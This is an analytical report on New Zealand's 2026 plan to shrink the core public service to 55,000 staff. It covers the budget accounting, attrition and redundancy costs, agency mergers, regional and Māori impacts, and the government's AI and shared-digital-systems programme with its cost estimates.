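The government counts a saving when it lowers an agency's budget, so these costs leave the headline figure unchanged but reduce what the agency can do with its remaining money. A department that pays someone to leave must cover the payment from its smaller budget or ask ministers for help.

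The Public Service Commission's *Workforce costs* (2026) reports that departments made 597 people redundant in the year to June 2026, at a total cost of $36.5 million. The average cost was $61,100 per person, about seven months of the average salary. The previous year's total was $80.4 million for 1,533 people, the highest on record. If all 8,700 departures were redundancies at the latest average, they would cost about $530 million, more than a fifth of the planned savings. If only a third were redundancies, the cost would be around $177 million, because attrition is much cheaper.

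Technology costs are harder to estimate. The Treasury lists long-term infrastructure and digital investment plans as a risk that could add $5 billion to $10 billion to spending, mostly after 2030. Its forecasts exclude these plans. The range covers infrastructure as well as computer systems, so subtracting it from the $2.4 billion would not give the net savings. The Budget entry also excludes the separate $3.9 billion estimate of digital savings.

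Such costs can grow. Oranga Tamariki, for example, is replacing its case management system and has warned of difficulties in moving its data and running the old and new systems side by side. The Treasury says changes to reduce those risks may make the project more expensive.

### Why the surplus forecast already includes the savings

The New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026) counts all three cuts in the Budget 2026 package, including those that have not happened. Savings in that package offset new spending within a single allowance.

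The New Zealand Treasury's *Budget 2026 package* (2026) lists $14.7 billion of new spending over four years, against $6.4 billion of savings and extra revenue. The agency cuts supply more than a third of the latter. Because the money is pooled, nobody can trace savings at one agency, such as Inland Revenue, to spending on a particular service, such as hospitals.

The spending also comes before most of the savings. The Treasury forecasts that the package will add $4.1 billion of costs in 2026/27 and only $0.5 billion of savings and revenue. By 2029/30 these will grow to $2.0 billion a year. Ministers have therefore already committed money that depends partly on agencies making cuts in 2027 and 2028.

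When the Treasury finished its forecasts in May, it had not yet removed some of the savings from agencies' baselines, and agencies had not yet identified where those savings would come from. The Treasury still counted them because Cabinet had agreed to the reductions and the staff target gave some reason to expect them. It had treated similar programmes the same way in 2011 and 2023. It listed the risk that the changes may take longer than planned or not deliver the full amount, but did not quantify it.

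The savings contribute to a forecast surplus of $2.6 billion in 2028/29, a year earlier than the Treasury had expected in December 2025. The agency cuts account for $892 million of that surplus, which would otherwise be about $1.7 billion. The forecast uses the government's preferred measure, OBEGALx, which is revenue minus expenses, excluding investment gains and losses and the state accident insurer. With the insurer included, the Treasury expected a small deficit that year despite the cuts.

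Higher tax forecasts did more to bring the surplus forward than all the Budget's decisions combined, improving the 2028/29 result by $3.1 billion compared with $1.1 billion. If the economy grew one percentage point a year more slowly than expected, tax revenue in 2028/29 would be about $6.3 billion lower, seven times what the agency cuts would save that year.

### The cost of dropping the cuts

The NZCTU argues that by counting future savings, Willis set a trap for a Labour-led government, which would have to find about $600 million a year to restore agencies' funding to its 2025/26 level. That figure is a four-year average and understates the eventual annual cost. Cancelling only the two 5% cuts would cost $393 million in 2027/28 and $786 million in each following year. Reversing the 2% cut as well would add about $106 million a year. Keeping funding in line with inflation would cost more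 still.

The constraint is real regardless of what Willis intended, but the accounting predates this government. The forecast that the Treasury cites as a precedent is from September 2023, when Labour was in office.

A new government could pay for the reversal by cutting elsewhere, raising taxes or accepting a smaller surplus. It could also use the money set aside for future Budgets, but only about $2.1 billion a year remains for Budget 2027. Cancelling the 5% cuts would use roughly a third of that. The Treasury estimates that the rising cost of existing services could require $2 billion to $3 billion a year if ministers fund it as they have in recent Budgets.

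A government that kept the cuts could also have to find some of that money if agencies fall short of their savings targets or ministers have to rescue a failing service.

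## Choosing which jobs go

Ministers set the total and the deadline, then left each chief executive to decide which jobs to remove. In June 2026 a member of the public asked the Public Service Commission whether it would cut any of its own posts in Northland or any Māori-specific roles. The Commission had made no decisions seven weeks after the announcement, according to its *Information request regarding Public Service Overhaul* (2026). In late October it was still asking departments for broad options for a 15% cut.

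A chief executive has five main ways to shrink a department.

| Method | What it saves | What it costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The salary of each person who leaves | Almost nothing at first | Gaps open wherever people happen to resign |
| Ending programmes | Salaries and programme spending | Some redundancy pay | The public loses a service, or ministers restart it |
| Merging agencies | Duplicate managers, support teams and offices | Restructuring and new systems | Years of disruption before any savings |
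| Sharing support functions | Duplicate contracts and systems | New shared systems | One failure affects many agencies |
| Redundancy | The salary of each person dismissed | $61,100 a person on average | Experienced staff leave |

A department must pay redundancy before it saves any salary. The average payment was $56,400 in 2024 (RNZ, 2024) and has risen slightly since. Ending a programme is the cleanest saving because it removes the work as well as the jobs, though Roche had warned Goldsmith that government had rarely managed it.

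Sharing support functions would save relatively little, by officials' own estimate. Crimp reported in *Govt to target back-office staff to slash billions* that the Commission would seek common suppliers of human resources and payroll systems for all departments. It expected to save $160 million over ten years, or $16 million a year, which is less than 2% of the annual budget cuts by 2028/29. Even if all the savings came from salaries, they would equal the pay for about 150 jobs, but much of the money would come from legal, purchasing and set-up costs.

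Most departments will combine several methods. In 2024 the Commission cut its own costs by 7.5%, partly by removing 25 senior leadership roles and reducing contract spending by 34% (RNZ, 2024).

### How many posts attrition could remove

The core public service had 63,912 full-time equivalent staff in June 2026, so departments must lose 8,912 to reach 55,000. If they also have to offset the 2,400 or so new posts that Tilo reported, the total rises to about 11,300. That may count some posts twice, because the 63,912 already includes any new posts that departments had filled by June. The true figure is probably between the two totals, which means cutting 3,000 to 3,800 posts a year, or 5% to 6% of the workforce.

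In theory, ordinary departures could account for all 8,700 job cuts. Unplanned turnover, the share of permanent staff who resign, retire or are dismissed in a year, was 10.8% in 2026 and 9.9% in 2025, according to the Public Service Commission's *Career development*. The estimates below assume that turnover stays at 10.8% while the workforce shrinks evenly to 55,000.

| Departments losing posts | Posts to remove | Departures over three years | Share to leave unfilled |
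|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,912 | 19,300 | 46% |
| All, offsetting new posts | 11,312 | 19,300 | 59% |
| All except Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and Education | 8,912 | 12,800 | 70% |
| The same, offsetting new posts | 11,312 | about 12,500 | about 90% |

If every department takes part, chief executives need to leave roughly half of all vacancies empty. If the three large front-line departments keep their staff, the others can replace only about three in ten of the people who leave, and perhaps as few as one in ten.

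Even these shares are optimistic. The Public Service Commission measures turnover separately at each organisation, so an analyst who moves from the Ministry of Justice to Corrections counts as a departure but is still a public servant. Departments can add to the departures in the table by letting fixed-term contracts expire, which the Commission's *Data drilldown* classes as planned turnover. But a department cannot choose who resigns. If ten prison nurses leave when ten payroll staff are surplus, it has to replace the nurses and still has ten payroll staff too many.

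In the coalition's first round of cuts, the public service workforce fell by 3,045 between December 2023 and June 2025. At turnover of about 10% a year, some 9,500 permanent staff would have left of their own accord in that time, about three times the reduction. Departments nevertheless made 2,341 people redundant, equal to 77% of the net reduction, according to the Public Service Commission's reply to an information request. About half of the redundancies in the first year were voluntary.

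If departments relied on redundancy to the same extent again, they would dismiss about 6,900 people to reach 55,000 staff, at a cost of around $420 million. They could dismiss fewer by slowing recruitment early, since new recruits made up 14.2% of staff in 2026, or about 9,000 people.

### Cutting posts that nobody holds

Announcements of job cuts often include vacant posts. Abolishing a vacant post does not help meet the target, which is based on the number of people employed, but it can free money the department had budgeted for the salary.

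| Proposal | Posts to go | Already vacant | Share vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business ministry merger, 2012 | about 140 | 84 | 60% |
| Ministry of Education, 2024 | 755 | 316 | 42% |
| Conservation technology staff, 2026 | 65 | 17 | 26% |
| MCERT, 2026 | 400 | 365 | 91% |

The Treasury's *Updated Workforce Implications of Budget 2024* (2024) estimated that agencies' savings would remove 2,300 full-time equivalent staff, and gave a separate figure of 1,500 for closed vacancies. Anyone adding up announced cuts to measure progress towards 55,000 would also need to separate staff reductions from closed vacancies.

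### Protecting the front line

Willis said she expected to hire more nurses and police officers, Newstalk ZB reported. Neither group counts towards the target, so hiring them will not show whether departments protected their own front-line jobs.

Just over 39% of respondents to the 2025 Public Service Census, a staff survey, had customer-facing roles, according to the Public Service Commission. The Commission's occupation figures for 2026 suggest a similar share. Inspectors and regulatory officers, a group that includes prison officers, made up 20.4% of the workforce, and social, health and education workers made up another 16.7%.

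Administrative and support functions grew by around 46% between 2017 and 2023, while front-line delivery roles grew by 18%, according to government figures in Chris Lynch Media's *Public service to lose thousands of jobs in productivity overhaul*. If every job falls into one of those two groups, the front-line share fell from about 44% to 39%. This supports Willis's complaint that the back office grew faster, provided the government classified the jobs sensibly.

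On these figures, about 39,000 people work outside front-line roles. If all 8,912 cuts fell on this group, it would lose 23% of its jobs, and if 11,300 did, it would lose 29%. Policy analysts, whom Willis singled out, number only about 3,800, so dismissing all of them would achieve less than half the cuts. Departments would also have to cut many jobs from groups such as information professionals, who make up 15% of the workforce, or about 9,600 people.

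Many of these people keep a public service running without meeting the public. Whether they count as front line or back office also depends partly on how their jobs are classified. In 2026 a new job classification moved about 500 central processing officers from the social, health and education group to the clerical group. Their work did not change, but anyone who treats clerical staff as back office would now count about 500 fewer people on the front line.

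Officials had warned Willis in 2023 that defining the two groups was difficult and could create perverse incentives. They suggested that she pick key occupations for the Public Service Commission to monitor. By 2024 she had acknowledged that a simple split was impractical, according to the Commission's *Preserving frontline service quality during fiscal restraint* (2024). Monitoring key occupations is still the better test, because a department can relabel a support job as front-line more easily than it can hide a fall in the number of prison officers or benefit case managers.

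### Merging about 40 agencies into 15 or 20

Roche's August 2025 plan would leave 15 to 20 agencies. News Wire reported that Willis wanted roughly 12, but she gave no final number in her May speech. The figure of 12 may come from her comparison with Finland.

Mergers can greatly reduce the number of agencies while cutting few jobs, because most of the agencies are small. Seven large departments (Corrections, Social Development, Business, Justice, Inland Revenue, Oranga Tamariki and Education) employ about 45,000 staff, or 70% of the total. That estimate combines the Commission's growth rates with 2025 figures from charitydata.co.nz's *Public Sector Workforce Intelligence*, a website that republishes Commission data. The other 32 agencies share about 19,000 staff. If mergers removed one in ten filled jobs across those 32 agencies, the total would fall by 1,900, around a fifth of what the target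 requires.

The creation of the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment in 2012 is a useful precedent. It put related work under one chief executive, but that did not make the work simple to run. Steven Joyce, the minister responsible, expected to save up to $11 million a year by combining four agencies, the NZ Herald reported. He expected 50 to 55 people to lose their jobs. The ministry now has nearly 6,000 staff, and Luxon has complained that it has to deal with 16 ministers.

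When the government announced the MCERT merger in December 2025, Bishop said the aim was "better government" and that there would be "efficiencies on the way through", according to RNZ (2025). Ministers did not present the merger, which covered agencies that then had around 1,300 staff, as a way to save money. Bishop argued that housing depends on transport and planning and that climate change affects all three, so he wanted "much more integrated advice". The Otago Daily Times' *Fears for jobs in 'super ministry'* noted that he also wanted back-office savings.

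On 14 October 2026, less than four months after staff moved across, chief executive Jeremy Lightfoot proposed cutting 24% of the ministry's roles, from 1,675 to 1,275 (News Wire, *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election*, 2026). He said the ministry had to save $50 million a year by 2028/29, on top of cuts inherited from the agencies it replaced. The Treasury's figures imply that the two 5% budget cuts will each take about $25 million a year from MCERT, for a total almost exactly equal to the required saving.

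Of the 400 roles, 365 were already empty, because the ministry had held vacancies open to limit redundancies. It had about 1,310 people in post, close to the 1,300 it had in December 2025. If it filled all 1,275 remaining roles, it would employ about 35 fewer people. The proposal would remove about a quarter of the ministry's roles but might contribute less than half a percent of the 8,912.

The savings could still be real. If MCERT's budget pays for all 1,675 roles, giving up 400 of them at the average public service salary would save about $42 million a year, most of the $50 million.

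Far more staff would be affected than the net figure suggests. According to a PSA statement cited by News Wire, the ministry would abolish 1,187 of its 1,363 permanent roles and make people apply for new ones. Permanent roles would fall to 1,075 and fixed-term roles from 312 to 200. The union also quoted the ministry's change document, in which the ministry warned that with fewer people it could not keep doing as much work in the same way.

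Lightfoot was due to make final decisions in early December, with people in their new roles by April 2027. On that schedule, the merger would take 16 months from announcement to working structure. It also required an Act of Parliament to abolish the Ministry for the Environment, which 583 of 588 submissions opposed. The merger reduced the number of agencies by only two. At that rate, getting from 39 agencies to 20 would take about ten more mergers. Mergers that ministers began in early 2027 would finish in mid-2028 at the earliest, leaving a year to find savings before the deadline.

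### Inland Revenue and the Department of Conservation

Inland Revenue has warned that it will have to cut hundreds of jobs because its budget will fall by 20% over three years, according to the PSA (2026). The union does not list the posts that would go. The sinking lid explains only part of the 20% fall. The Treasury's savings figures imply that Inland Revenue will lose about $95 million a year by 2028/29, or 12% of its eligible baseline. Inflation or the end of temporary funding could account for the difference.

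"Hundreds" of job losses is plausible either way. Saving $95 million from salaries alone would mean cutting about 900 jobs, or 18% of Inland Revenue's staff. Yet the department added 349 staff in the year to June 2026, mainly to check that people pay their tax. If ministers want to keep those investigators, the cuts will have to fall on other staff.

Managers at the Department of Conservation presented a firmer proposal on 1 July 2026, covering the staff who run its computer systems. It would abolish 65 roles, 17 of them vacant, and create 40 new ones, according to the PSA's *AI and cost-cutting drive big upheaval for half of DOC’s IT team* (2026). The 48 people affected would compete for the 40 jobs, so at least eight would miss out. The department said its reasons were the need for "genuine savings", a plan to embed AI across its work and a move towards more commercial activity. Staff had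 eight working days to respond.

The PSA accepted that AI was already saving rangers time, for instance by processing images from live cameras and monitoring traps on the Heaphy Track, but it objected to losing the people who understand the systems. Rangers depend on those systems to track breeding birds and to stay in contact in remote areas, so the technology team is a good example of back-office staff whom front-line workers need.

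The union put the department's share of the national target at about 370 jobs over three years, assuming that every department shrinks by 14%. The technology proposal would remove a net 25 roles. The department's budget cuts reach about $57 million a year by 2028/29. Cutting 370 jobs at the average public service salary would save $39 million a year, so the department would have to find another $18 million from conservation projects, property or further job cuts.

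Some departments have already completed cuts. According to the Public Service Commission's staff count, 18 agencies shrank and 21 grew in the year to June 2026. The Ministry of Health lost 115 full-time equivalent staff, or 15.8%, after a restructure. The Treasury lost 61, about a tenth of its workforce. The Department of Internal Affairs lost 343, but about 140 of those moved to the Commission with the Government Digital Delivery Agency and are still public servants.

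All of these reductions came before the first budget cut took effect in July 2026, so they belong to earlier savings rounds. Such reductions do not always last. The Ministry of Education proposed removing 755 positions in 2024, but it added 350 staff in the year to June 2026, mostly to support pupils with learning needs and to fill important jobs that had long been vacant.

### Wellington and the regions

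Wellington has 41.2% of public servants, according to the Commission figures that Tilo cites. If it took a proportional share of the cuts, it would lose about 3,700 jobs, or 4,700 if departments also had to offset all the new posts. The PSA (2026) gives a slightly different split, with 55% of staff outside Wellington, including 21% in Auckland and 10% in Canterbury. If cuts matched those shares, Auckland would lose about 1,900 jobs and Canterbury about 900.

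Wellington will probably lose more than an equal share of the jobs. Head offices and policy teams cluster there, while prison officers and child-protection social workers live near the prisons and families they work with. The more ministers protect the front line, as they have promised, the more of the losses will fall on the capital. Tamatha Paul, the Green MP for Wellington Central, has said the city cannot withstand another round of cuts, either financially or in morale.

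### Māori-focused roles

Some public servants advise on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, or help departments work with Māori communities. Current and former staff told Te Ao Māori News that earlier restructures had weakened the teams that do this work. One said that managers kept asking the same few Māori colleagues for cultural advice. Cutting specialist roles would leave more of that work to people whose jobs do not formally include it.

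Nobody keeps an official tally of such roles, but the known cases are substantial:

- Te Arawhiti, the office for relations between Māori and the Crown, lost 49 roles and transferred another 44 to Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development.
- Te Puni Kōkiri proposed changes in April 2026 that the PSA said could bring its total losses to more than 100 roles, about 21% of its workforce. Its staff fell by 40, or 9.5%, in the year to June.
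- The Ministry of Justice proposed closing a team that supported the Crown's part in inquiries by the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty.

The government also abolished the Māori Health Authority in 2024, but its staff were never part of the core public service.

The first round of cuts reduced Māori-focused work but did not make Māori employees, who work in every kind of job, redundant at a higher rate than others. Of the 2,341 people whom departments made redundant up to June 2025, 373 were Māori. That is 15.9%, slightly below their 16.6% share of the workforce that year.

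The next round could be different, depending on which departments shrink most. Māori make up 24.2% of staff at the Ministry of Social Development, which faces the largest budget cut of any agency, but only 9.3% at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. A 14% reduction at Social Development would remove about 1,300 jobs. If those cuts fell in proportion to the ministry's staff, Māori would lose about 310 of them.

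## Introducing AI and shared digital systems

Ministers expect technology to do some of the work of the people who leave. Willis called AI "a basic expectation" for public bodies, but her joint National Party statement with Goldsmith named no tools, tasks or dates. Chief executives have mostly made those choices themselves. In *Delivering Digital Government*, a review that Roche commissioned, technology suppliers said that agencies were working out how to use AI on their own and saw no clear position from the centre (Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, 2026).

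The government has given agencies some central direction on AI. The New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI work programme* sets out plans for a standard method for checking AI systems, safety certification and a marketplace of suppliers. The one-page *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* adds a central hub where agencies can share tools, standards and registers of the AI they use. However, Littlewood and colleagues wrote that the government "has AI activity rather than an AI strategy", and that the national AI strategy of July 2025 set no timelines, milestones or measurable outcomes for the government's own use.

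Training also began on a small scale. In May 2025 Collins announced classes for senior leaders and a basic course for other staff, which started with about 50 people from ten agencies, according to Scoop's *AI Training To Boost Public Sector Productivity*. Singapore requires all of its 150,000 public servants to take AI training.

### What agencies already use

Agencies reported 545 uses of AI in the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* for 2026, twice as many as a year earlier (New Zealand Government, *cross-agency AI survey*, 2025). Of these, 31% were in operation and the rest were still in planning or testing (New Zealand Government, *cross-agency AI survey*, 2026). Littlewood and colleagues report the share in operation in 2025.

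| Survey | Organisations reporting | AI uses | Uses per organisation | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 108 | 2.9 | – |
| 2025 | 70 | 272 | 3.9 | about 54 (20%) |
| 2026 | 59 | 545 | 9.2 | about 169 (31%) |

The number of AI uses in operation roughly tripled in a year, while the headline figure doubled. But the survey doesn't measure how many people or hours each use involves, so a note-taking tool in one office can count as much as a system that thousands of staff rely on. Many of the 2025 entries were also duplicates, with several agencies working on the same idea.

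The best-documented case of generative AI, which writes new text in response to an instruction, comes from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports that in March 2026 seven people there used Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters, and staff then checked the drafts. The ministry and Victoria University assessed the trial together and found significant efficiency benefits, provided that people controlled and reviewed the work.

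They also found four kinds of fault in Copilot's drafts: material made up by generalising, content that strayed into other ministers' responsibilities, the wrong tone and unfilled blanks. Most reviewers accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessment said made errors more likely to get through. It still relied on a "robust human review step" to contain that risk. The light editing could mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers were not reading closely, and a trial with seven people is too small to show which.

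The assessment recommended that new staff not use AI for their first six months, so that they learn the work, and that people then be allowed to use it for harder letters as they gain experience. It also proposed extending AI to "all common processes" within 12 to 24 months, and considering it for briefings and Cabinet papers. The ministry told Pennington that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. It is already testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with less supervision. The assessment described one that would sort letters by difficulty, look up the relevant policy and write a first draft for a person to review.

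In the same month as the trial, the ministry abandoned its draft AI policy. Six of its units had contributed to the draft, and staff and the PSA had made almost 90 submissions. Some raised concerns about risk assessment, training and Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about Māori. The ministry said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. That is defensible for a tool staff use every day, but the ministry did not tell the people it had consulted, and it made the change before it knew how well its reviewers caught mistakes.

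Other agencies use AI to recognise patterns rather than to write. RNZ's *New Zealand public services reveal details about their AI use* (2025) describes surgical risk assessments at Health New Zealand and the monitoring of cameras on fishing vessels for the Ministry for Primary Industries. Health New Zealand has also tried "ambient" AI, which listens in the background, in emergency departments. Health New Zealand's staff are not counted in the 55,000 target, so time saved there cannot help departments reach it.

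The largest published savings came from ordinary digitisation, in which software follows fixed rules and people fill in forms online. Inland Revenue spent about $1.5 billion over several years replacing a 1980s mainframe and more than 400 old applications. It redesigned its processes at the same time, filling in much of a taxpayer's information in advance. Littlewood and colleagues report that 99% of its transactions are now digital and that it saved $500 million in administration. Its workforce fell by almost 1,300 between 2017 and 2021. The New Zealand Traveller Declaration, another success, replaced the paper arrival card, and travellers now complete about 72% of declarations online.

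Inland Revenue's experience is good evidence that technology can shrink a department, but weaker evidence for the present plan. Inland Revenue had stable policy, several years of funding and executives who treated the project as their top priority, and it spent the money before it collected most of the savings. Departments now face a three-year deadline and falling budgets.

### Shared platforms and central buying

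AI tools work poorly if an agency's records are in old systems that cannot exchange data, so the government's larger digital plan concerns those systems. In August 2025 Cabinet agreed to centralise decisions about buying and investing in technology. In December it endorsed a "target state", a common design that agencies must work towards, according to the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government* (2026).

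The design depends on "digital clusters", groups of agencies that share a system. An agency could share a payroll system with one group and a case management system with another, without merging with any other agency. Officials thought that about 15 clusters would balance lower costs against the risk of one failure stopping everything. The smallest agencies would give up their own technology teams and get their systems from a larger agency or a cluster.

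The public would see the change mainly through a Government App and a digital identity credential, which would let people prove who they are without sending the same documents to each agency. In *Sir Brian Roche keynote*, Roche (2026) argued that New Zealanders experience government as one body while it still operates as many. Collins also promised Cabinet three "joined-up" services in which AI would help people find information and get help from several agencies at once. She said human oversight of decisions would stay "firmly in place" and that people could still use traditional channels.

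Cabinet gave the GDDA a broad role in all this. It would set strategy and standards, lead buying decisions for most departments and many Crown entities, manage shared systems and run some of them itself. By June 2028 Collins expected:

- ten clusters to be under way
- 15% less planned technology investment than in 2024
- four million digital identity credentials
- two million downloads of the Government App

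These targets measure activity better than results. A cluster can be under way without having switched off any old systems, and people can download an app without ever opening it.

### The $3.9 billion estimate

When she announced the plan in *Public Service Digital Transformation Accelerates*, Collins said that central buying and investment could save up to 30% of the $13 billion that the public sector expected to spend on technology over five years, or up to $3.9 billion. In her Cabinet paper from the same month, she forecast that savings would come much more slowly.

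| Cumulative savings ($ billion) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| By year three | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| By year five (straight line between years three and seven) | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| By year seven | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| By year ten | 3.7 | 5.9 |

Under the Cabinet forecast, savings would not reach $3.9 billion until after year seven, even in the high case. Linear interpolation between the published figures gives at most about $2 billion by year five, half of what Collins announced. The Cabinet paper's target for June 2028 is a 15% reduction in planned investment, also half of Collins's figure of 30%.

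Part of the saving would also come from cancelling projects that would never have received funding. The $13 billion is the total that 46 agencies said in 2024 they intended to invest, a sum officials called "unsustainable and unaffordable". Cancelling such projects lowers that total but gives departments no money to spend on anything else. According to the Public Service Commission paper, most savings in the first three years would be avoided costs of this sort.

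The timetables for the job cuts and the digital savings do not match. The sinking lid takes about $1.5 billion from agencies over the three years to June 2029. The digital plan is forecast to save $200 million to $330 million in its first three years, at most about a fifth as much, and mostly by avoiding future spending. Shared systems may make government cheaper in the 2030s, but departments will have to find nearly all of the money for the 2029 deadline elsewhere.

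The calculations came out in July 2026 in the Public Service Commission's (2026) reply to a request under the Official Information Act, the law that lets people ask for government documents. The accounting firm PwC built the model for the Government Chief Digital Officer. It works in four main steps:

1. It takes agencies' answers to a 2024 survey, in which they chose a spending range, and uses the midpoint of each range as the actual sum.
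2. It sorts 46 agencies into 15 clusters and assumes that each cluster needs only one system for common jobs such as payroll and finance.
3. It halves the number of centralised systems, such as servers, data storage and staff computers.
4. It applies a percentage saving to running costs, staff and planned projects, with a smaller percentage for projects already under way.

The Commission withheld many of the detailed settings, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result. They also cannot trace the slides to the Cabinet paper. The digital officer's staff changed the model after PwC handed it over, and the Commission warns that the documents "may not reconcile with each other" or with the Cabinet figures. It describes the model as a tool for testing scenarios, not an independent check on the numbers officials put into it.

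The savings estimate could be too low or too high. Some agencies did not answer the survey, and it missed any investment planned since 2024, so PwC's slides describe the spending data as "significantly understated", which would make the estimate too low. But the model also assumes that the government will carry out the whole plan and have the capital to pay for it, and the savings would be smaller if it did not. The risk of an overestimate is more worrying, because a September 2025 Cabinet paper, quoted by Littlewood and colleagues, reported that 59% of core digital projects were behind schedule and that 85% of digital investment in planning or delivery was rated "high risk".

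Officials told Collins in November 2025 that work on the MCERT merger had "tested and confirmed the validity of the model". That work could not have confirmed the model because the merger was still a proposal, and officials had only applied the model's assumptions to another set of agencies. Testing the model would mean comparing its forecast with what MCERT spends on technology once it has combined its systems.

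### What the rapid review found

Soon after the GDDA moved to the Public Service Commission, Roche gave three people from outside government three weeks to examine it. Adrian Littlewood had run Auckland Airport, Justin Gray had managed the technology company Datacom, and Matt Crockett had led large business restructures. Roche published their Digital Reset Plan on 2 July 2026.

The reviewers found that nobody had a complete picture of what the government spends on technology. Agencies hid small projects inside operating budgets because the approval process, designed for large construction projects, was too slow. Two related agencies in the same building separately sought suppliers for new service systems until someone stopped the process. A large agency built its own payments system although another agency already had a working one. In 2024 agencies judged only 13.3% of their planned digital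 investment suitable for others to reuse. The reviewers thought this was far too low given how many needs agencies have in common.

The GDDA had 170 full-time equivalent staff, cost $42 million a year and recovered about $20 million, mostly by charging other agencies. It had some formal powers but, according to the Public Service Commission's (2026) summary of the review, "limited influence over key decisions on funding, design and procurement". One agency head told the reviewers that the GDDA's advisers "just helped us to admire the problem". Another said they had negotiated a much better deal with a large supplier than the GDDA had got for the whole of government.

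The reviewers relied heavily on interviews, disguised the examples and did not name the people they interviewed. Agencies that dislike central control also have a reason to criticise the body that exercises it. Even so, the complaints came from agencies, suppliers and former staff, and they match what Cabinet had heard in 2025 about duplication and weak central powers.

In 2013 a government programme identified payments, data exchange and digital identity as the foundations of better services. The reviewers wrote that almost 13 years later, none of the three was in place. Luxon's examples of the house buyer and the mother seeking tax credits depend more on identity checks and data exchange than on AI.

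Littlewood and colleagues recommended three changes that they said would work only together.

One proposal is for the government to first review every digital project, stop the least valuable and move their money to the best. It would concentrate on digital identity, data exchange and AI, with one agency accountable for each. A committee of chief executives would then approve projects as a company's investment committee does. Technical experts would advise the committee, and ministers would oversee it.

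The reviewers recommend a smaller, more expert GDDA. It would keep strategy, standards, checks on projects and major supplier contracts, and hand projects and everyday services to other agencies. They based this mainly on Australia, whose Digital Transformation Agency told them that combining the two roles would "guarantee failure". Britain and Singapore also separate the roles, but each keeps a dedicated central delivery team within the same organisation. The foreign evidence is therefore stronger for dividing the work clearly than for having no central delivery team.

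Finally, the Treasury should replace the slow approval process and accept more risk on small projects. The reviewers cited Health New Zealand, where leaders found it easier to get approval for a $12 billion annual wage bill than for a $20 million digital project. A 5% saving on that wage bill would be about $600 million a year. The Treasury thought better technology in health could bring the country its biggest lasting benefit.

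The review's summary ended with a warning to have the organisation and money in place before "committing publicly to an aggressive technology improvement agenda". Willis had publicly committed to such an agenda six weeks before Roche released the review.

### Cutting the agency that leads the digital plan

On 11 November 2026 the Public Service Commission proposed to cut the GDDA's permanent roles from 158 to 113 and its fixed-term roles from 14 to one. News Wire reported the details from a PSA statement. Twenty-four of the permanent roles were vacant, which leaves 134 people for 113 jobs. The Commission's corporate services team would gain a net 18 roles, so the Commission's total workforce would shrink by less than the GDDA's.

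The GDDA would stop running digital services and would instead advise other agencies. The unit that supports govt.nz, the government's main website, would close. It also supports the public service jobs board, the open data catalogue and the marketplace where businesses sign up to supply government. A separate unit for Māori digital work and relations with the Crown would also close, and its tasks would be spread across the Commission.

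Duane Leo, a national secretary of the PSA, called the plan "incredibly short-sighted" because it would remove experience from the team meant to help every other agency use technology. He said the proposal did not make clear who would support the websites. The union also objected that the Commission had started a large restructure four days after an election, while a caretaker government was in office.

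The Commission had not published a reply when News Wire reported the plan, but Roche had explained his reasoning in July. He said the GDDA had to be "fit for purpose" for the wider transformation and that the review was about how the system worked, "not about individuals". The reviewers had written that the GDDA had too many people for its core duties and that the jobs board was a distraction from those duties.

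The proposal follows the review's advice on size and scope, but the union has identified a real gap. Littlewood and colleagues advised making the GDDA smaller, but also rebuilding its expertise and finding the right host for each service. If another department takes over govt.nz, it will need staff to run the site, and those staff will also count towards the 55,000. Without a named host, the Commission risks removing the people who run a service before anyone else is ready to take it on.

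Consultation closed on 2 December, and no decision had been announced by 5 December. The reviewers had wanted the GDDA reorganised by August 2026, but the Commission does not expect the new structure to be in place until mid-April 2027. The central team will therefore still be reorganising during much of the first year of budget cuts.

### What the AI would cost

RNZ found little detailed modelling of AI's costs in the advice behind the 55,000 target. Officials told ministers that by late 2025 the back office had 4,500 more staff than the front line. The back office includes the people who buy, connect and secure AI systems, and officials said that cutting it carelessly could affect services and slow "the uptake of new technology".

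The digital plan had no new funding either. In November 2025 officials told Collins that they were not seeking extra money yet, although they would need investment to get the full benefits. They expected to bring business cases to Budget 2027 and noted that a case for a whole programme can take up to 18 months to prepare.

Andhov (2026), a professor of law and technology at the University of Auckland, argued in *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people* that New Zealand was badly under-prepared for AI across the public service. According to The Spinoff's *The government is betting on AI*, she pointed to licence fees, upgrades, auditing and oversight as continuing costs. She also said that AI companies were subsidising today's prices to win customers. Prices may rise, though competition between suppliers could lower them, so it is safer for a business case to test several prices.

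The software may be one of the smaller costs. British officials spent £240 using an AI tool to analyse more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on water. Fitting AI into an agency's records, rules and daily work usually takes much more money and time. A full business case would cover at least the following.

| Cost | Why agencies would pay it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and computing | Suppliers charge for as long as staff use the tools | Every $500 a year per employee would cost $27.5 million across 55,000 staff |
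| Preparing and connecting data | AI needs records it can reach and read | Agencies hold data in separate databases with few common standards |
| Running two systems | The old system must work until the new one does | Oranga Tamariki has warned of this difficulty |
| Training | Staff need to know the work and the tool's faults | The business ministry's assessment would keep new staff off AI for six months |
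| Checking | People must read what AI produces | Staff had to review the ministerial letters that Copilot drafted |
| Security and data storage | Agencies hold sensitive personal information | One large agency had to use AI tools based in Australian data centres |
| Redundancy pay | Some people will not leave by choice | $61,100 a person on average |
| Failed projects | Some systems never work as planned | The business ministry wrote off about $50 million on a biometrics project |

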